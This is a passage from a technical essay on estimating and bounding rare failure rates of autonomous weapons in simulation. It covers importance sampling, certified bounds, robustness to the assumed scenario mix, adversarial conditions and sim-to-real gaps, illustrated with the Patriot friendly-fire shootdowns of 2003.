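Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network to choose the distribution of disturbances at each step from the system's current state, so it can leave most of a run nearly undisturbed and add disturbances when they matter. One test system was a model of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. The network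 learned to enlarge the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The table gives the average size of the error in the estimated failure probability, as a share of the true probability, over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
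| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The gains are large, but the "true" probabilities are themselves estimates from 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs. The pendulum would have fallen about 196 times in those runs, which leaves a standard error of 7 per cent, about as large as the error the table gives for state-dependent sampling. Such methods would be most useful at a failure rate of one in a billion, but 10 million plain runs would then almost certainly contain no failure and could not be used to check the methods' estimates.

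### Adaptive stress testing and the likelihood of one path

Adaptive stress testing, a form of most-likely failure analysis, disturbs a system step by step and looks for the most probable path (sequence of disturbances) to failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Corso and colleagues give a cost function for this search. While a run stays safe, its cost reflects how far it is from failure. Once it fails, the cost is $-p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the likelihood of the path $x$, so a more probable failure has a lower cost. To minimise the cost, the program first looks for a failure and then for a more likely one.

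However, the likelihood of a single failure path can be far lower than the weapon's failure rate, which is the total probability of all the paths on which it fails. Suppose jamming pushes a weapon's position reading left or right with equal probability at each of 200 steps. Every path then has a probability of about 1 in $10^{60}$. The most likely failure has this same probability for a weapon that fails on one path and for a weapon that fails on half of all paths, although the second weapon has a failure rate of 50%.

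If the disturbances vary continuously, $p(x)$ is a probability density, so its value depends on the units. If each step has one position error, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres divides the density of a 200-step path by $10^{400}$ without changing the weapon's behaviour. A failure rate has to count every failing path, but Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) note in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* that searches of this kind tend to settle on a single type of failure.

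### How an estimate can be precise and 100 times too low

Arief, Bai and colleagues warn that centring $q$ on the most likely failure is not enough when failures lie in several places. Suppose a simulated weapon fails under a certain kind of jamming, with a total probability of 1 in a million. It also fails near flooded fields, where reflections confuse its camera, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The search has found only the jamming failures, so the testers choose a $q$ that draws half its scenarios from them. This gives each of those scenarios a weight of 2 in a million.

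In 10,000 runs, the testers see about 5,000 failures, so they estimate $p_{\text{sim}}$ at 1 in a million, with a standard error of 1 per cent. The true figure is 101 in a million, so their estimate is too low by a factor of about 100, and they have no reason to doubt it because the confidence interval is narrow.

Importance sampling is still right on average, but any one series of runs will probably give too low an estimate. If $q$ produces a flooded-field failure once in a billion runs, the testers have one chance in 100,000 of seeing one in their 10,000 runs. If they did, its weight would be 100,000 and the estimate would jump to about 10, which is impossible for a probability. The average is right only because this rare result offsets the 99,999 low ones. Running more simulations hardly helps. A million runs would cut the standard error to 0.1 per cent but would still contain no flooded-field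 failure 99.9 per cent of the time.

Arief and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their example, a single disturbance follows a bell curve, and the system fails if the disturbance goes too far in either direction. If the limits are 4 standard deviations above the mean and 3 below, the failure probability is 138 in 100,000. A tester who centres $q$ on the upper limit will get an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low, because a run drawn from $q$ has only about a one in a trillion chance of landing beyond the lower limit. The spread of the observed results looks reasonable, so the usual checks do not reveal the mistake.

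The same error has turned up in experiments. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a two-dimensional problem with two main failure points as a test case. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50 per cent too low, while mostly reporting a relative error below 5 per cent. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, but a weapon's testers would not know beforehand how many curves they needed. In Delecki and colleagues' pendulum test, cross-entropy estimates were 54 per cent too low on average and hardly varied from trial to trial. The method had learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, although it could fall in either.

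These errors are only about a factor of two because the missed failures were roughly as probable as the ones found. Nothing in the runs limits how large the error can be. Testers can start several searches from different places, as Delecki and colleagues did with 10 or 20 sampling chains, and compare the failures each finds. This makes a miss less likely, but searches that agree may still have missed some failures.

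### Upper bounds from safe runs

Arief and colleagues responded by deliberately overestimating the probability of failure. Their method, Deep-PrAE, assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario ends in failure, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in all respects. If a run is safe, then every scenario that is milder in all respects is safe too. For example, if a simulated drone stays on course in a wind of 10 metres per second with a sensor error of 3 degrees, testers can rule out failure in every scenario where neither the wind nor the sensor error is greater.

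Each safe run shows in this way that a box of scenarios is safe. The method treats everything outside the boxes as a possible failure. This outer region contains every scenario that fails in the simulator, including those that no search has found, so its probability is at least $p_{\text{sim}}$. The testers estimate the region's probability by importance sampling with several bell curves, each centred on a "dominating point", the most likely scenario in its part of the region.

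The boxes leave a jagged outline with many such points. A simulation of one car following another had 5,644, and searching for them all was slow. Arief and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to draw a smoother outline, then moved it outwards until it again enclosed everything the safe runs had not cleared. This left 42 points. They report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, were then enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

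The bound depends on the monotonicity assumption, which seems plausible for wind or braking distance but doubtful for recognition. A little dust may make a lorry look like a radar vehicle, while thick dust hides the lorry completely. After a safe run in thick dust, the method would count lighter dust as safe too, including the scenarios in which the weapon attacks, so the "upper" bound could be too low. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method directly gives no guarantee where the assumption fails. They also assume that the disturbances follow bell curves, or other distributions in which extreme values are similarly rare.

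### A certified upper bound

A more recent method does not require monotonicity. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) present it in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, and DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes it for a general audience in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. A "viable initial set" is a set of starting conditions from which a system should behave safely. Engineers often work out this set using a simplified model. The method bounds the probability that a system starting within the set will fail under a more detailed model.

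The testers first look for failures with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untested scenarios and how uncertain each prediction is. They use it to choose runs near the apparent boundary between safety and failure. They then build a distribution $h$ concentrated on the failure-prone region and mix it with $Q$:

$$q(x) = \alpha\,h(x) + (1-\alpha)\,Q(x).$$

Because a share $1-\alpha$ of the draws always comes from $Q$, no weight can exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at one half, for instance, the largest possible weight is 2. This cap makes it possible to prove a bound for any number of runs. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

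$$p_{\text{sim}} \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the importance sampling estimate and $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results. The square root allows for the variation that the testers saw, and the last term for large weights that they may have missed by chance.

In the flooded-field example, with $\alpha$ at one half and 10,000 runs, about 5,000 scenarios come from $Q$, and there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is a flooded-field failure. If none is, the estimate would still be about 1 in a million. But at 95 per cent confidence the bound's last term alone is about 1 in 580, so the bound stays well above the true 101 in a million. With a million runs, about 50 flooded-field failures would appear, each with a weight of about 2, and the estimate would rise to roughly the right value.

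This protection requires many runs. At 95 per cent confidence the last term is about $8.6\,W_{\max}/N$, while $N$ plain Monte Carlo runs without a failure give a bound of $3/N$. To certify a rate of 1 in a million with $\alpha$ at one half, the testers would need more than 17 million runs, compared with 3 million plain runs if none of them failed. For a weapon that almost never fails in simulation, plain sampling may therefore need fewer runs. The new method is more useful when the failure rate is close to the permitted limit, because plain sampling then produces failures and its bound falls slowly.

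Dietrich and colleagues tested the method only on fairly common failures. One system was a car braking behind another, with a failure rate of 0.85 per cent. The other was a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights and failed in about 1.37 per cent of runs. At a confidence level of 99.9999 per cent, a million runs of the drone gave a bound of 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent from plain sampling. The bound held even though the learned region had missed some of the failures. But this improvement is little evidence of how well the method would perform on failures that occur once in a million runs.

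The proof requires independent runs from a $q$ whose density the testers can calculate. They also need a rule that correctly labels each run as safe or failed, and $Q$ must assign zero probability to conditions outside the set under test. They must therefore fix $q$ before the certification runs begin and cannot count the runs they used to find the failures. They also cannot try several values of $\alpha$ and report only the lowest bound unless they correct for the number of attempts.

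The confidence level accounts only for random variation in the sampled simulation runs. If many teams repeated the certification with the same simulator and the same $Q$ but fresh random runs, at least 95 per cent of them would get a bound no lower than $p_{\text{sim}}$. According to DNV, the guarantee holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the operating distribution is appropriate. The confidence level does not account for the chance that either condition is false.

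## How much does the probability depend on the scenarios and threats assumed?

A certified bound on $p_{\text{sim}}$ holds for one assumed distribution $Q$, which the analysts choose. A hypothetical weapon illustrates how much this choice matters. It makes an unintended engagement once in a million uses in routine conditions, once in 10,000 near friendly forces or civilians, and once in 100 under jamming and decoys. In this example, the simulator has all three rates exactly right. The overall rate is their average, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The table gives this rate for a quiet border and for a contested front, with contributions in failures per million uses.

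| Condition | Share on the quiet border | Contribution | Share on the contested front | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98.99% | 0.99 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Near friendly forces or civilians | 1% | 1 | 30% | 30 |
| Jamming and decoys | 0.01% | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| All uses | 100% | about 3 | 100% | about 1,031 |

The same weapon has a failure rate of about 3 in a million on the border and about 1 in 1,000 at the front, which is roughly 345 times as high.

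Even the low figure depends on how often jamming occurs, which is hard to know. If jamming affected 0.1 per cent of uses on the border instead of 0.01 per cent, the rate would rise from 3 to 12 in a million, though an analyst might describe both shares as "almost never". To show with 95 per cent confidence that jamming affects no more than 1 use in 1,000, the army would need records of 2,995 representative uses without any jamming, by the same formula used for trials without a failure.

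Testers can avoid some of the difficulty by reporting a separate failure rate for each condition, so that a commander can weight the rates by how often each condition is expected in a particular place. But testers have to simulate each condition often enough to estimate its rate. A million runs drawn from the border mix would include only about 100 with jamming, and about one of those would fail. If testers instead simulated 10,000 engagements under jamming, they would see about 100 failures and could estimate the failure rate under jamming to within about 10 per cent.

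### Limits on the effect of a wrong mix

Analysts who cannot state the operational distribution $P$ may still be able to defend a claim about how far it departs from $Q$. Suppose they can show that no scenario is more than $L$ times as likely in real use as under $Q$. Adding up the failing scenarios gives

$$P(F_{\text{sim}}) = \sum_{x \in F_{\text{sim}}} P(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in F_{\text{sim}}} L\,Q(x) = L\,p_{\text{sim}}.$$

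In the example, jamming is 1,000 times as common at the front as on the border, so $L$ is 1,000 and the limit is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate is about a third of that, because the other conditions are either less common at the front or more common by a smaller factor.

With this limit, many simulated runs can make up for some ignorance about $P$. The 30 million clean runs described earlier put $p_{\text{sim}}$ below 1 in 10 million. Even if some scenarios were up to 1,000 times as common in war as the analysts assumed, the failure probability would be no more than 1 in 10,000, provided the simulator was otherwise accurate.

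$L$ is hard to justify. No finite $L$ exists if $Q$ assigns zero probability to a condition that occurs in war. $L$ also becomes very large when a scenario is a long sequence of events, because small mismatches multiply from step to step, as they do in importance sampling weights. Analysts therefore do better to set $L$ for how often broad conditions occur, such as the share of uses under jamming, and to argue separately that the scenarios within each condition have about the right proportions.

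Total variation distance is a more familiar measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of scenarios. If this distance is $d$, then

$$P(F_{\text{sim}}) \le p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

At a distance of 0.01, the two distributions never differ by more than one percentage point in the probability of any event. But a difference of that size can raise the failure probability by up to 0.01, which is 10,000 times a rate of one in a million. It rises by the full 0.01 if 1 per cent of uses move from conditions in which the weapon always works to conditions in which it always fails. If those uses move from routine conditions to jamming, in which the example weapon fails once in 100 uses, the increase is 100 in a million.

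Measuring $P$ this closely would also take a lot of data. With 1,000 equally common kinds of scenario, an army would need records of about 1.6 million uses for the recorded frequencies to typically be within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the true ones. Total variation distance is more useful for a weapon that fails once in ten uses, because adding 0.01 to its failure probability would hardly change anyone's opinion of it.

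### Distributionally robust estimates

A distributionally robust estimate replaces the single distribution $Q$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of distributions that the analysts consider possible. They then report the highest failure probability that any member of the set produces:

$$p_{\text{robust}} = \max_{P' \in \mathcal{U}} P'(F_{\text{sim}}).$$

Analysts can build the set from either of the measures above. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln\big(P'(x)/Q(x)\big)$ when scenarios come from $P'$. If the divergence may be at most $\eta$, the highest failure probability is the larger value of $r$ that solves

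$$r \ln\frac{r}{p_{\text{sim}}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p_{\text{sim}}} = \eta.$$

The table shows what several sets do to the border estimate of 3 in a million.

| Distributions in the set | Highest failure rate per million uses |
|---|---|
| No scenario more than 10 times as likely as under $Q$ | 30 |
| No scenario more than 1,000 times as likely | 3,000 |
| Total variation distance up to 0.001 | 1,003 |
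| Total variation distance up to 0.01 | 10,003 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence up to 0.001 | about 280 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence up to 0.01 | about 1,840 |
| Up to 30% of uses near friendly forces or civilians and up to 10% under jamming, other proportions fixed | about 1,031 |

The same simulation results can therefore support any figure from 30 to 10,003 in a million. A large set of distributions can also be far too pessimistic. The divergence between the border mix and the front mix is about 1.41. A set that allowed this much divergence would include the front, but its robust estimate would be about 14 in 100, roughly 140 times the true rate there. The worst distribution in such a set gives extra probability to exactly the scenarios in which the weapon fails, including the rare failures in routine conditions, and not only to those with jamming. The set in the last row avoids this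 overestimate by letting only the shares of the three conditions vary.

No calculation inside the simulator can determine how large the set of distributions should be. An army with thousands of recorded uses could choose a set that would contain the true distribution with 95 per cent confidence, as long as future uses resembled past ones. Without such records, someone has to choose the size by judgment. A developer who wants approval has reason to prefer a small set, and a tester who chooses a large enough set will reject any weapon that has ever failed in simulation.

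One way to make this choice explicit is to calculate how wrong the assumptions can be before the weapon exceeds its permitted failure rate. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and 1 per cent of uses are near friendly forces or civilians. The example weapon would stay within that limit if jamming affected less than about 0.98 per cent of uses. Intelligence officers can debate whether an enemy is likely to exceed that share without having to understand uncertainty sets.

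### Why war is harder to predict than traffic

Developers of driverless cars can measure much of $P$. They can send out cars with cameras and count how often pedestrians step into the road, and traffic mostly stays similar from month to month. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues could put separate figures on adverse scenarios in winter and in summer. Nobody has comparable counts for an unused weapon in a future war, and records of the last war describe a different enemy, often in a different country.

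The natural starting point for $Q$ is the concept of operations, the military's description of how and where it intends to use the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that for autonomous systems this description is often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or inconsistent. It also lists the realism and availability of data among testers' problems.

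Soldiers may also use a weapon in ways its developers did not expect. During the Gulf War of 1991, a battery of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for so long that a timing error made its tracking imprecise. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not prioritise it because they discounted the possibility that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. This was a failure to intercept rather than an unintended engagement, but the specialists' mistake was about $P$, because they had given a low probability to something that crews actually did.

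Live trials may not correct these assumptions. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile-defence systems need very different software settings in field tests and in real use. The failure rate measured in a trial may therefore be for a weapon configured differently from the one used in combat, facing a different mix of scenarios.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

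A pedestrian does not study a car's software to find out which coat will make it fail to brake. An enemy may well study a weapon's weaknesses, and then the share of each condition is partly the enemy's choice. Let $A$ be the conditions that the opponent can create, $\pi(a)$ the share of uses in which condition $a$ occurs, and $r(a)$ the weapon's failure rate in that condition, averaged over the weather and everything else that neither side controls. Whatever the shares are,

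$$\sum_{a \in A} \pi(a)\,r(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} r(a).$$

An opponent who wants the weapon to fail, knows its weaknesses and can create any of the conditions will create the worst one every time. The two sides of the formula are then equal, and the relevant figure is the probability of failure in the worst condition rather than an average over the expected mix. For the example weapon, that is the 1 in 100 under jamming.

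This limit does not depend on the shares, so testers can use it when they have no idea how often the enemy will jam. But it depends on how finely they divide the conditions. Suppose all the failures under jamming occur when the enemy parks a certain type of decoy among civilian lorries, and the weapon then attacks a lorry half the time. If this arrangement makes up 2 per cent of the simulated jamming scenarios, the average failure rate under jamming is 1 in 100. An enemy who discovers the arrangement and uses it every time can raise the rate to 1 in 2.

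This makes a failure found by falsification more informative than it would be in traffic. The desert weapon described earlier would encounter a tractor and trailer against a low sun by chance only once in 100 million uses. But an enemy who knew about the error could park tractors along the weapon's route in the evening, so the failure's natural rarity gives little assurance. The enemy may still find a worse failure.

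Real opponents will probably do less than this. They usually do not know what the recognition software gets wrong. They have a limited number of jammers, and a jammer reveals its position when it transmits. They may not want an unintended engagement either. Most of the time an enemy wants to save its own tanks, and the best way to do that may not be the best way to make a weapon hit a bus. But an enemy could use an attack on civilians as propaganda, and hiding tanks among civilian vehicles may cause such attacks even if nobody wants them.

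If the opponent can create the worst condition in at most a share $c$ of uses, and the other uses follow the expected mix, the failure rate is at most

$$(1-c)\,p_{\text{sim}} + c\,\max_{a \in A} r(a).$$

For the example weapon on the border, a $c$ of 1 per cent gives a limit of about 103 in a million, and a $c$ of 10 per cent gives about 1 in 1,000. Both are much lower than 1 in 100. Intelligence about how many jammers the enemy owns could support a value of $c$, but could hardly support a probability for every scenario.

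The value of $c$ will change, however. If jamming began at 0.01 per cent of uses and doubled every week, it would exceed 10 per cent after ten weeks, and the failure rate would rise from 3 in a million to just over 1 in 1,000. Every use gives the enemy a chance to learn, and an enemy that captured an intact weapon could run its own falsification searches. An army would therefore have to re-estimate $c$ throughout a war. It would have to decide separately whether to accept a weapon based on its failure rate in the worst condition or its average failure rate.

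### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft without enemy deception. The system was operating in a mode suited to a different kind of war, with different air traffic.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the mismatch to the system's origins. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement. In its automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it meets the Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system. An engineer from the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles. Hawley considers that much automation reasonable for fighting a nuclear war at the edge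 of space, but Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. The Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 and, according to Hawley, came to trust it too much. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

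The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop tactical ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, which engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth a probable success.

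The first friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down was a British Tornado, ZG710, on the night of 22 March. It was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew interrogated the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe, equipment that answers a coded radio query) and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard.

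The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors, none of them an Iraqi action. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had based these on the many types available around the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Crews had also been trained for generic threats rather than for Iraq's weapons or for false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

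*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The F-16 fired first. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, its anti-radiation missile damaged the battery's radar but caused no casualties. The Defense Science Board states that the F-16 pilot, in turn, mistook the battery for an enemy one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire, so counting only aircraft shot down may miss an unintended engagement that the pilot prevented.

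On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile too. The agreement made both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain how they had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

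Hawley's account differs in that nobody deliberately ordered an attack. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that the automatic mode could not fire without a second check. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In both accounts, the agreement between the batteries is weak evidence, since the same conditions could mislead them all.

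The Defense Science Board gives the often-quoted ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles as 4,000 to 1. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so the ratio is nearer 4,600 to 1. The Board calls Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol a poor match for these conditions, although the protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks. It also estimates that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even an error that was very unlikely on any one observation could kill someone.

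The two shootdowns give very different failure rates depending on what counts as a use. If each of the 60 fire units could have observed every sortie, there were about 2.5 million observations and less than one shootdown per million. The rate is 1 in 20,500 per sortie and, by Hawley's count, 2 in 11 per engagement. Of the three, the rate per engagement depends most on the mix of traffic. Suppose Patriot had operated in the same automatic mode, with the same rate of mistakes per sortie, in a war with ten enemy missiles for every friendly sortie. It would then have shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 205,000 missiles it engaged.

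Even with a correct ratio, the estimate could have been poor, because the conditions tended to occur together. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for communications equipment from the United States. It therefore lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace, and the inquiry believed that the missing communications links may also have contributed to its difficulty in obtaining the codes for a second type of IFF. Suppose a battery lacks the airspace picture in 1 case out of 50 and the codes in 1 case out of 50. An analyst who treated these as independent would expect both together in 1 case out of 2,500, but if the same missing equipment causes both, they occur together in 1 case out of 50.

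The analysts could have learned of the IFF problem from training exercises. The Defense Science Board found that the main encrypted type had performed very poorly in many of them, as it did in Iraq, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board recommended a repair, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control by operators. It also expected future wars to involve simultaneous attacks by missiles and aircraft, so criteria fitted closely to Iraq in 2003 could be wrong again. Air defences on ships can make the same kind of error. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024.

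A simulator that included friendly aircraft on approach with silent IFF could have reproduced the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft met the programmed criteria simply by descending towards its base. At the rate seen in Iraq, a million simulated sorties would contain about 49 shootdowns, more than enough to notice. The false track that preceded the loss of the F/A-18 would have been harder to reproduce, because the simulator would also have had to model the interference in the radar.

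## Can a bound be carried from the simulator to the real weapon?

A bound on the simulated failure probability does not cover cases where the real weapon fails but the simulated one works, such as failures caused by radar interference that the simulator doesn't model. To apply the bound to the real weapon, testers also need to bound the probability of these missed failures.

In any scenario where the real weapon fails, the simulated one either fails too or does not. Therefore

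$$P(F_{\text{real}}) \;\le\; P(F_{\text{sim}}) + P(F_{\text{real}} \setminus F_{\text{sim}}).$$

Both terms on the right use the operational distribution $P$. The first is at most $L\,p_{\text{sim}}$, so testers can bound it using simulated runs and the factor $L$. The second is the rate of failures that the simulator misses, either because it lacks a relevant condition or because it behaves wrongly. For example, suppose the radar-hunting munition attacks a lorry carrying a satellite dish. Testers who repeat the scene in a simulator without dishes will see no attack, so they count one missed failure.

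### What 300 matched trials can show

If the testers draw the live trials at random from $P$, matched trials directly measure the rate of missed failures, which is the share of trials in which only the real weapon fails. If 300 trials contain no such case, the $3/n$ rule puts this rate below about 1 per cent. With the first term below 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of 30 million clean runs, the bound on $p_{\text{real}}$ is about 1.01 per cent.

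But if none of the 300 live trials ended in failure, those trials alone would give a bound of 1 per cent. Using the simulator makes the bound slightly worse, because it adds a term and the two limits have to share the 5 per cent chance of error. Showing in this way that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take at least 29,956 matched trials, as many as without a simulator.

A better analysis of the same data cannot avoid this unless it adds an assumption. Two weapons could share a simulator that shows no failures. One might behave as simulated, while the other might fail in 1 per cent of real scenarios because of something the simulator leaves out. Their simulated runs would be identical, and the second weapon would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 live trials without a failure. Any method that accepts the first weapon after 300 clean trials would therefore also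 accept the second 5 per cent of the time.

Simulation helps more when some live trials fail and the simulator reproduces those failures. Without simulation, six failures in 300 live trials give an upper bound of about 3.9 per cent on the failure rate. If the simulated weapon failed in the same six trials, and its overall failure rate under $P$ is 2 per cent, the bound falls to about 3 per cent. However, when a weapon attacks the wrong target in 2 per cent of its trials, repairing it is more important than tightening the bound.

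Randomness can loosen the bound. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, point out that repeated robot trials from the same starting conditions can end differently. Suppose a weapon and its simulated version each fail in 1 per cent of runs, at random and independently of each other. Almost every real failure then counts as missed, because the matching simulated run usually succeeds. The bound is therefore about 2 per cent, even though the simulated failure rate equals the real one.

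Some guarantees exclude missed failures by assumption. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds a robot's failure probability from simulated runs alone, however complex the simulator is. The basic bound assumes that the simulator represents the robot's random behaviour exactly. The paper also derives wider bounds that allow for a specified difference between simulation and reality. But *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) notes that such a bound is valid only if the assumed difference is correct, and that a cautious assumption widens the bound.

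Simulation can miss many real failures. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and a small racing car that follows a set line. The arm's simulator modelled the contact between the block and the tip of the arm, but not the arm's movement. A predictor built only from simulation found the real failures with 11 per cent accuracy for the arm and 36 per cent for the car. Adding a limited number of hardware runs raised the accuracy to 89 and 100 per cent respectively.

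Parashar and colleagues chose these hardware runs from conditions the simulator had marked as safe, and spread the runs as widely as possible across them. For a weapon, this would be a good way to find failures the simulator missed. But runs chosen this way are not a random sample from $P$, so they do not give a failure rate.

### Margins larger than the simulator's error

Testers can do much better if they know how wrong the simulator can be. Let $m_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $m_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the margins by which the simulated and the real weapon avoid failure in scenario $x$, with failure at zero or below. If the two margins never differ by more than $e$, the real weapon can fail only where the simulated margin is $e$ or less:

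$$p_{\text{real}} \le P(m_{\text{sim}} \le e).$$

Suppose a loitering munition must stay inside an assigned area, and engineers can prove that its simulated and real positions never differ by more than 40 metres. The testers draw 30 million simulated flights from $P$, and all of them stay more than 40 metres inside the boundary. The testers can then be 95 per cent confident that the real munition leaves the area in fewer than 1 flight in 10 million. This bound requires no live evidence beyond what the engineers needed to prove the 40-metre limit.

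The proof matters, because a limit that merely held in every trial is much weaker. If the error exceeds $e$ in a share $\varepsilon$ of scenarios, the bound becomes

$$p_{\text{real}} \le P(m_{\text{sim}} \le e) + \varepsilon.$$

Even if the position error stayed below 40 metres in 300 live flights, $\varepsilon$ could still be 1 per cent, which is no better than before. The same problem affects the method in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), which uses hardware tests to find a bound on the gap between simulation and reality that holds with a minimum probability. The method adds this bound to the model, then verifies the robot's controller in simulation with no further hardware tests. Without an assumption about how the gap varies, showing that the bound holds with at least 99.99 per cent probability would take about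 30,000 hardware tests.

In a study of a four-legged robot, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, assumed that the margin and the gap change smoothly with the test conditions. One search looked for the conditions $d$ with the smallest simulated margin, and another for those with the largest gap. Subtracting one from the other gives a lower limit on the real margin:

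$$\min_d \mathbb{E}[m_{\text{real}}] \;\ge\; \min_d \mathbb{E}[m_{\text{sim}}] - \max_d \mathbb{E}\,|m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{sim}}|.$$

If each search has a 97.5 per cent chance of finding a valid limit, the result holds with about 95 per cent probability. But $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random disturbances, so the result limits only the average margin in the worst conditions. A robot with a comfortable average margin could still fall over in one run out of 20.

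Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for flight. A munition's thrust and fin movement are limited, so a small error in the modelled drag leads to a limited error in position. Engineers can measure drag in a wind tunnel and check the predicted path at the highest speeds and in the strongest winds they expect.

Recognition has no comparable limit. The munition attacks when its recognition program's confidence is above 0.9, so a simulated score of 0.2 for a lorry leaves a margin of 0.7. But one satellite dish missing from the simulation could raise the real score to 0.95. Because scores range from 0 to 1, engineers who know nothing more about the program can prove only that the simulated and real scores differ by at most 1, which is larger than any margin.

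*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) contains a formula that shows how much depends on smoothness. It concerns robots that learn in simulation while keeping some cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit $d$. The real cost is at most

$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N_{\text{real}}),$$

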